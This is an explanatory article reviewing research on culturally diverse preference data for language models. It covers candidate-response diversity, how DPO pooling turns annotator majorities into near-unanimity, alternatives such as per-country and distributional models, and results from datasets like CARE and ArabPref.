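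The researchers also repeated the experiment with simulated participants, using GPT-4o to play each person from their PRISM profile. The simulations put the four versions in roughly the right order overall, but they were much worse at predicting individual judgements, raised different topics and were far more alike than the real people. Newer models may simulate people better. On this evidence, though, a builder who has too few older women from India should not make up the shortfall with simulated ones, who would probably agree with one another much more than real women do.

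## How candidate responses, pooling and training change what is learned

Someone tells a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. One annotator would prefer a reply that draws on the person's faith, and another would prefer one that says healing takes time. If all the candidate responses are secular, the religious annotator still has to pick one, and will probably choose by warmth or length. If they pick the warmest, the dataset records a preference for a warm secular reply, and training makes such replies more common.

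Zhang and colleagues use a similar example to argue that a dataset can't show a preference for something no model produced, wherever its annotators live. Annotators also don't control how the dataset's builders combine their choices or how developers train on them, and both affect what the model learns.

### What 21 models offered

To find out how much models' answers vary, Zhang and colleagues gave the everyday requests from their five-country survey to 21 models from early 2025 or before. Each model answered every request 20 times. GPT-4o compared each answer with the balanced response that survey participants had seen, and judged which was more secular-rational or more self-expressive. This put the models on the same 0 to 1 scale as the people. GPT-4o's judgements matched the team's hand labels 80 to 91 per cent of the time, depending on the language and the dimension.

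The team reports that the models' English responses leaned secular-rational and self-expressive, and matched the preference scores of only 41 per cent of people. It counted a person as matched if their score on each of these two dimensions was at least as high as the lowest score any model received on it.

Chance alone scatters people's scores widely enough to produce a figure close to 41 per cent, so that figure doesn't show that the other 59 per cent of people hold values the models ignore. Suppose the lowest model scores were at the midpoint, 0.5, and people picked at random among the traditional, balanced and secular responses. With three scored choices on each dimension, a person would have a 17/27, or 63 per cent, chance of scoring 0.5 or more on one dimension, and about a 40 per cent chance of doing so on both.

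The evidence that the models' answers lack variety is stronger. Annotators usually see at most four candidate responses, so the team checked how often a set of four contained at least one response expressing a given value. On average across the models, only 15 per cent of sets included a response expressing traditional values, and 30 per cent included one expressing survival values.

If every answer had the same independent chance of being traditional, finding at least one traditional answer in 15 per cent of sets of four would put that chance at about 4 per cent. An annotator would then need to see about 23 answers to have a 60 per cent chance of finding a traditional one. Raising the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks each token, did not reliably help either. At a higher temperature, a model can still give the same secular advice in different words.

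### Generating different responses together

Models can write a religious reply to someone who is grieving, but they rarely do so by default. Zhang and colleagues therefore propose negatively correlated sampling, in which one kind of response makes others of that kind less likely. They do this by instructing a single model to write all four responses in one output and to make them represent diverse values. Each response depends on the ones before it, so the model is less likely to repeat itself. Although the instruction names no specific values, coverage of traditional values rose from 15 to 60 per cent, and of survival values from 30 to 53 per cent.

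The team then tested whether better coverage changes what a model can learn. It took the opening prompts from PRISM and prepared three sets of candidate responses:

- answers that Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrote independently
- PRISM's original answers, which came from a different, older group of 21 models
- answers that Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrote together

GPT-4o chose the response in each set that best expressed a given value, such as traditional values. The team trained two Llama models on these choices, and GPT-4o compared their answers with those of the original models. The table shows how often the trained model's answer won after DPO, first for the 8-billion-parameter model and then for the 70-billion-parameter model. A win rate of 50 per cent means training made no difference.

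| Value the training aimed for | One model, written independently | 21 models, written independently | One model, written together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49%, 50% | 56%, 53% | 81%, 82% |
| Secular-rational | 53%, 51% | 53%, 52% | 70%, 64% |
| Survival | 51%, 58% | 62%, 60% | 81%, 85% |
| Self-expression | 68%, 59% | 63%, 62% | 96%, 87% |

Generating the candidate responses together helped far more than using many models. If four answers are equally secular, choosing the most traditional one is close to random, and training on such choices teaches the model very little. When one answer clearly differs, the model can learn from the choice what to change.

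The team says its method improved results for every value and every training method it tried, but its figures include an exception. When the team simply showed the smaller model ten examples of preferred answers, examples from the sets written together gave a win rate of 43 per cent for survival values. That is worse than no change, and worse than the 49 per cent from PRISM's original answers. The team also overstates the failure of ordinary candidates, since several of the win rates in the middle column are around 60 per cent.

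The preferences in this experiment came from GPT-4o rather than people. It in effect simulated an annotator who always picks the most traditional response, and it also scored the results. Using the same judge throughout makes the comparison between candidate sets fair, but the trained model may partly have learned what GPT-4o classes as traditional. On 120 comparisons that the team labelled by hand, GPT-4o matched the labels 86 per cent of the time for traditional versus secular-rational values and 78 per cent for survival versus self-expression.

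Community Alignment uses responses written together, so its annotators had more varied options than PRISM's. But about 40 per cent of the sets in the coverage test still contained no traditional response. The variety also depends on what one American company's model produces when asked for diverse values. That model might offer a bereaved Hindu in Varanasi a vaguely spiritual reply that a local priest would not recognise. Builders could let annotators reject all four responses and write their own, which would take more time but show what was missing.

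### How pooling turns a majority into near-unanimity

Even when the candidate responses are good, developers have to combine the choices of annotators who disagree. Suppose 60 per cent of a country's annotators prefer response A and 40 per cent prefer B. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the fitted reward difference is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

Training then raises the average reward, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the reference model. Researchers call this a KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The exact solution weights each response's starting probability by e^(r/β), so if A and B start out equally likely, the odds of A against B become

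e^((r(A) − r(B))/β) = e^(ln 1.5/β) = 1.5^(1/β)

If 60 per cent of preferences favour A and β = 0.1, the odds of the model giving A are 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 57.7 to 1, so it gives A about 98 per cent of the time.

With β = 1, the odds stay at 1.5 to 1, which keeps the 60–40 split. The Bradley–Terry model takes the logarithm of the annotators' odds to get a reward difference, and the solution with a penalty of 1 exactly reverses that step. A smaller penalty increases the reward difference before the reversal, which exaggerates the majority preference. The table shows the result for other splits, again with equal starting probabilities.

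| Annotators who prefer A | Model gives A, β = 1 | Model gives A, β = 0.1 | Model gives A, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 69% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 80% | 80% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

CARE and ArabPref both used a β of 0.1 for DPO, and Zhang and colleagues mostly used 0.05 in the experiment above. Real models will not match these percentages exactly, because developers stop training before it reaches the exact solution and models can write many responses besides A and B. But the problem may be worse than the table shows for a dataset like CARE, which would not record the 40 per cent, so training could push the model past 98 per cent.

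A β of 1 is not a good general remedy, because it also weakens training where people agree. Suppose 95 per cent of annotators prefer a correct answer, but the starting model gives a wrong one ten times as often. With a β of 1, the trained model's odds of giving the correct answer would be 19 × 0.1, or 1.9 to 1, so it would still be wrong about a third of the time.

Keeping the 60–40 split would also please fewer people. A model that always gives A gives 60 per cent of users the answer they prefer. If it instead gives A 60 per cent of the time and B 40 per cent, without knowing who is asking, that falls to 52 per cent (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). This is a good reason to follow the majority when giving a single reply to an unknown user. But the other 40 per cent then never get the answer they prefer, and a developer who looks only at the finished model can't tell that this minority exists.

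### Alternatives to pooling everyone

Developers could train a separate model for each country. The computing required need not be prohibitive, since each of Zhang and colleagues' DPO runs on the larger Llama model took at most four hours on 32 graphics processors. But developers would have to maintain and test every model separately, and each would learn from less data. ArabPref has 1,219 English training pairs for Egypt and only 417 for Mauritania. Separate models would also still misrepresent disagreement within each country, turning a 60–40 split among Egyptians into 98–2 in an Egyptian model.

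A single model can learn different preferences for different countries if the prompt shows which country is relevant. Each ArabPref prompt concerns a particular country, so the model can learn different answers about alcohol for Lebanon and Saudi Arabia. In *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, an early attempt to combine shared and local preferences, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) collected prompts in several languages that people had marked as harmful everywhere or only in a particular place. They aimed to reduce both kinds of harm across six languages and reported little loss of general ability. This approach helps less when someone asks in Arabic how to word a message to an uncle and doesn't mention a country.

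Personalisation adjusts the model to each user, so it can serve a religious Parisian and a secular one differently, but it needs information about both. Few users would make as many comparisons as the median Community Alignment annotator, and a new user has made none. A company that infers religion or politics from chats also has to store sensitive information, and may tell people only what they like to hear.

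Lin and Wei (2026), in *CommunityBench*, propose aligning models with communities as a compromise. They argue that one model for everyone neglects minority norms, while a model for each person is too expensive and has too little data. Their benchmark contains 12,149 questions from 6,919 communities on Reddit. The best of 17 models, given a description of a community and usually about four possible replies, picked the community's favourite 40 per cent of the time, compared with about 25 per cent for guessing.

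The models did worse when they had to predict how opinion within a community was divided. The reply they predicted would get the largest share was the real favourite at most 35 per cent of the time. They also did worse on small communities than on popular ones. These results come from Reddit votes, which depend partly on who saw a comment, and from models that are no longer the newest. Still, they suggest that a developer can't yet replace a minority's own answers with a model's predictions. Lin and Wei's approach also assumes that members of a group mostly share values, which is more plausible for people who chose to join a forum than for people born in the same country.

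Distributional methods preserve disagreement between annotators. Instead of giving every response a single score, a reward model can learn to predict that 60 per cent of people would choose A, or that a response's ratings are widely spread. Doing this well requires several people's judgements of the same responses, so the builder covers fewer prompts for the same money. Community Alignment's prompts with ten or more annotators suit this research. The developer still has to decide what the model should say when people disagree.

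Researchers who use social-choice methods treat that decision as a kind of election and look for the fairest voting rule. Different rules can pick different winners. Suppose 60 per cent of people would rate response A at 9 out of 10 and response B at 7, while the rest would rate A at 1 and B at 6. A would win a majority vote, but B has the higher average, at 6.6 against 5.8, and its lowest rating from either group is 6, against 1 for A. Ordinary preference data record only that 60 per cent chose A, so a builder who wanted to use a different rule would have to collect ratings too. Someone would also have to make the political decision of which groups count.

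Sometimes one response can cover several views. An answer about serving wine in Amman could explain that many guests would object and that some hosts serve it anyway. This is often the best solution for advice, but it makes answers longer and can't work for a wedding toast.

### What training on CARE changed

The remaining questions are whether training on these datasets improves a model and whether the annotators are responsible for any improvement. The table shows the scores out of 10 that GPT-4o gave to answers from four small models before and after Guo and colleagues trained the models on CARE with DPO.

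| Model | Chinese culture | Arab culture | Japanese culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 3.53 → 3.61 | 2.11 → 2.38 | 2.34 → 2.35 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 3.78 → 4.88 | 3.30 → 3.86 | 2.63 → 3.11 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.28 → 7.61 | 4.61 → 5.06 | 3.78 → 3.97 |
| Gemma2-9B | 6.49 → 6.89 | 5.33 → 5.84 | 5.09 → 5.28 |

Every model improved on every culture, by as much as 29 per cent for Llama on Chinese culture. Guo and colleagues conclude that preference training strengthens strong models but does little for weak ones. Mistral's results fit this conclusion, since it started lowest and gained least on every culture, and its scores on Chinese entities and literacy fell. The results for the other three models don't, because Llama started lowest of the three on each culture and gained the most. A more cautious reading is that a model needs some knowledge of a culture before preference training can help,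 and that beyond this point weaker models have more room to improve.

Guo and colleagues also tested the Swallow models, versions of Llama, Gemma and Mistral with extra pretraining and instruction training in Japanese. For Llama and Gemma, this extra training raised scores on Japanese culture more than CARE's native-speaker rankings did. Llama's score rose from 2.63 to 5.69 with the extra training, and then to 6.01 with CARE. Gemma's rose from 5.09 to 6.51, and then to 6.61.

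One way to estimate how much the native speakers contributed is to compare CARE with a machine-translated version of UltraFeedback, which nobody from the culture had judged. On Arab culture, models trained on CARE scored between 0.01 lower and 0.22 higher than models trained on the translated data. On Chinese culture, all four models scored higher with CARE, by 0.07 to 0.73. But UltraFeedback covers general topics, so some of CARE's advantage probably comes from its cultural questions.

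Another of the team's comparisons largely removes this problem. It compared DPO on native speakers' rankings with MAPO, a method in which the model being trained writes its own candidate responses, here to CARE's questions, and a translation model scores them. Across the four models and three cultures, DPO did better in nine cases out of twelve, but its average advantage was only about 0.12 points out of 10. Some of that advantage may come from the responses the native speakers ranked rather than from their rankings, because nine models wrote those responses and some were much stronger than the model being trained.

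### Native, foreign and mixed questions

Guo and colleagues also trained Llama3.1-8B on "native" pairs, "foreign" pairs, or half of each, using 675 pairs per run for Chinese and 547 for Arabic. These labels describe the culture each question is about, so the experiment does not compare native with foreign annotators. A "foreign" pair in the Chinese run might concern German customs, but Chinese speakers still ranked the responses.

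The mixture gave the best scores on local culture. The paper reports improvements from 4.69 to 4.87 for Chinese culture and from 2.98 to 3.50 for Arab culture. Its introduction attributes them to mixing local and foreign questions, but its results section attributes them to adding native pairs to training that had used only foreign pairs.

If the results section is right, training on questions about other countries alone would have raised Llama's score on Chinese culture from 3.78 to 4.69, most of the way to the 4.88 it reached with all of CARE's Chinese training data. The model would mainly have learned to write fuller or clearer answers, which helps with any question. In Arabic, however, training on foreign questions would have lowered the score from 3.30 to 2.98. Either way, the experiment is evidence about which questions to include and doesn't show whether local annotators are better.

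### ArabPref compared with CARE

Liang and colleagues trained three small models on ArabPref, on the Arabic part of CARE, and on both. The table gives their scores after DPO for cultural appropriateness, on a scale of 1 to 5. GPT-4o was again the judge.

| Model and language of answers | Before training | CARE | ArabPref | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, English | 3.23 | 3.85 | 3.78 | 3.78 |
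| Llama-3.1-8B, Arabic | 3.13 | 3.24 | 3.49 | 3.76 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, English | 3.41 | 4.28 | 4.26 | 4.38 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, Arabic | 3.89 | 4.21 | 4.01 | 4.27 |
| Jais-adapted-7B, English | 3.41 | 3.99 | 4.33 | 4.39 |
| Jais-adapted-7B, Arabic | 3.40 | 3.36 | 4.24 | 4.28 |

ArabPref did better than CARE in three of the six cases and worse in the other three, though only its advantages with Jais were large. With KTO, which trains on single responses labelled good or bad instead of on comparisons, ArabPref did better in all six. Combining the two datasets usually gave the best DPO results.

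On the multiple-choice questions, by contrast, CARE raised Jais's accuracy in Arabic from 39.4 to 45.6 per cent, while ArabPref raised it only to 40.2. For Qwen, the two datasets produced accuracies within a percentage point of each other in both English and Arabic. Qwen did best when trained on both datasets, which raised its accuracy from 63.3 to 68.6 per cent in English but only from 57.6 to 58.7 in Arabic.

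GPT-4o's judgements were not always consistent either. In Arabic, it gave Jais 4.28 for cultural appropriateness after training on both datasets and 3.36 after training on CARE alone. But in direct comparisons of the two versions' answers, it rated the CARE-only version better more often, by 49.6 per cent to 42.6. Liang and colleagues report a correlation of just over 0.60 between GPT-4o's scores and people's, which is high enough to detect large improvements but leaves a lot of room for error.

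### Why these results don't test residence

Residents apparently checked only ArabPref's test data. The comparison was therefore between rankings by CARE's Arab students abroad and Gemini's summaries of travel advice and online posts, so it doesn't show how residents' judgments compare with those of students abroad.

The datasets differ in many other ways. ArabPref has about 48 times as many training pairs as the 644 questions in CARE's Arabic training set. It covers conduct, while CARE also covers history, proverbs and other parts of the world. ArabPref's rejected responses describe discouraged behaviour, while CARE's are the lowest-rated answers. A model trained on ArabPref has an advantage on ArabPref's own test, because Gemini drafted the training and test pairs from the same kinds of sources. A model trained on CARE may have a different advantage, since GPT-4o wrote some of CARE's candidate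 responses and could favour a model that had learned to write in a similar style.

Much larger models that were trained on neither dataset did better than the small trained models. On ArabPref's test, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 4.91 for cultural appropriateness in English and 4.87 in Arabic, while the best scores for the small trained models were 4.50 and 4.42. On CARE's test, DeepSeek-V3 averaged 9.16 for Chinese culture, 8.04 for Arab and 8.45 for Japanese. Among the small models in the CARE table, only Qwen came close, and only on Chinese culture.

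These large models' results show that a high score on these tests isn't evidence that residents trained the model. They don't prove that residents are unnecessary, because the models have had plenty of other kinds of post-training, possibly including work by annotators in the countries concerned. A developer who only needs accurate descriptions of customs may do better to invest in a larger model than in a few thousand preference pairs.

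In a controlled test, residents and another group, such as emigrants or well-read outsiders, would choose between the same responses, and each group's choices would be used to train a separate copy of the same model. A new panel of residents would then compare the two models' responses without knowing which model wrote which. If the panel didn't prefer the residents' model, the money spent on screening annotators for residence would have brought no improvement that users could notice.

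### How much culture the rest of the training data contain

Preference data are only a small part of what a model learns from. In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu and colleagues used a language model to label whether 5.6 million pieces of text had cultural content. The texts came from public datasets from several stages of training.

| Stage | Dataset | Share with cultural content |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | CulturaX | 65% |
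| Instruction training | Dolci Instruct | 12% |
| Preference training | UltraFeedback | 18% |
| Reasoning training | OpenThoughts | 0.8% |

The team describes the share as declining steadily through training, but it is higher in the preference data than in the instruction data. The figures are low mainly because mathematics, which rarely involves customs, made up about 42 per cent of the labelled instruction data and 89 per cent of the reasoning data.

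The size of the drop from pretraining is also uncertain. The team labelled whole documents from CulturaX but only the users' prompts in the later datasets, and a short prompt has less room for a cultural reference. The team's sample was also spread far more evenly across languages than CulturaX is. The table uses only one dataset for each stage, and other datasets could give quite different results. In Aya, for example, 68 per cent of the prompts had cultural content.

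The available cultural content is unevenly spread across countries. Among the Arabic texts in CulturaX with cultural content, 19 per cent concerned Egypt and 11 per cent Saudi Arabia, while Morocco, Iraq and Syria accounted for about 5 per cent each. Before preference training begins, a model has therefore been trained on far more text about Egypt than about Mauritania. If it has been trained on too little about Mauritania, a Mauritanian annotator may have to choose between two poor answers.

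Sahu and colleagues tried two ways of using instruction training to improve how models handle culture. Training only on the examples with cultural content, about 15 per cent of the data, raised accuracy on NormAd, a test of adapting to different countries' social norms, by just 0.2 percentage points and lowered accuracy in mathematics by 5. Keeping all the data and adding labels, such as the place and kind of culture each example concerned, raised the NormAd score by 8 points without harming mathematics, though the score on a test of everyday cultural knowledge fell by 1 point. Such labels are cheap to add, and they could also help a model trained on pooled data learn which preferences belong to which country.

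The rest of the training data can easily outweigh residents' choices. If a developer added all 2,914 of CARE's training questions to UltraFeedback's roughly 64,000 prompts, CARE's questions would make up about 4 per cent of the total. Later training on reasoning, which has almost no cultural content, might then weaken what the model had learned from them. Sahu and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how much cultural knowledge models lose in post-training, so a developer who wants to keep residents' preferences should test for them again after the last training stage.
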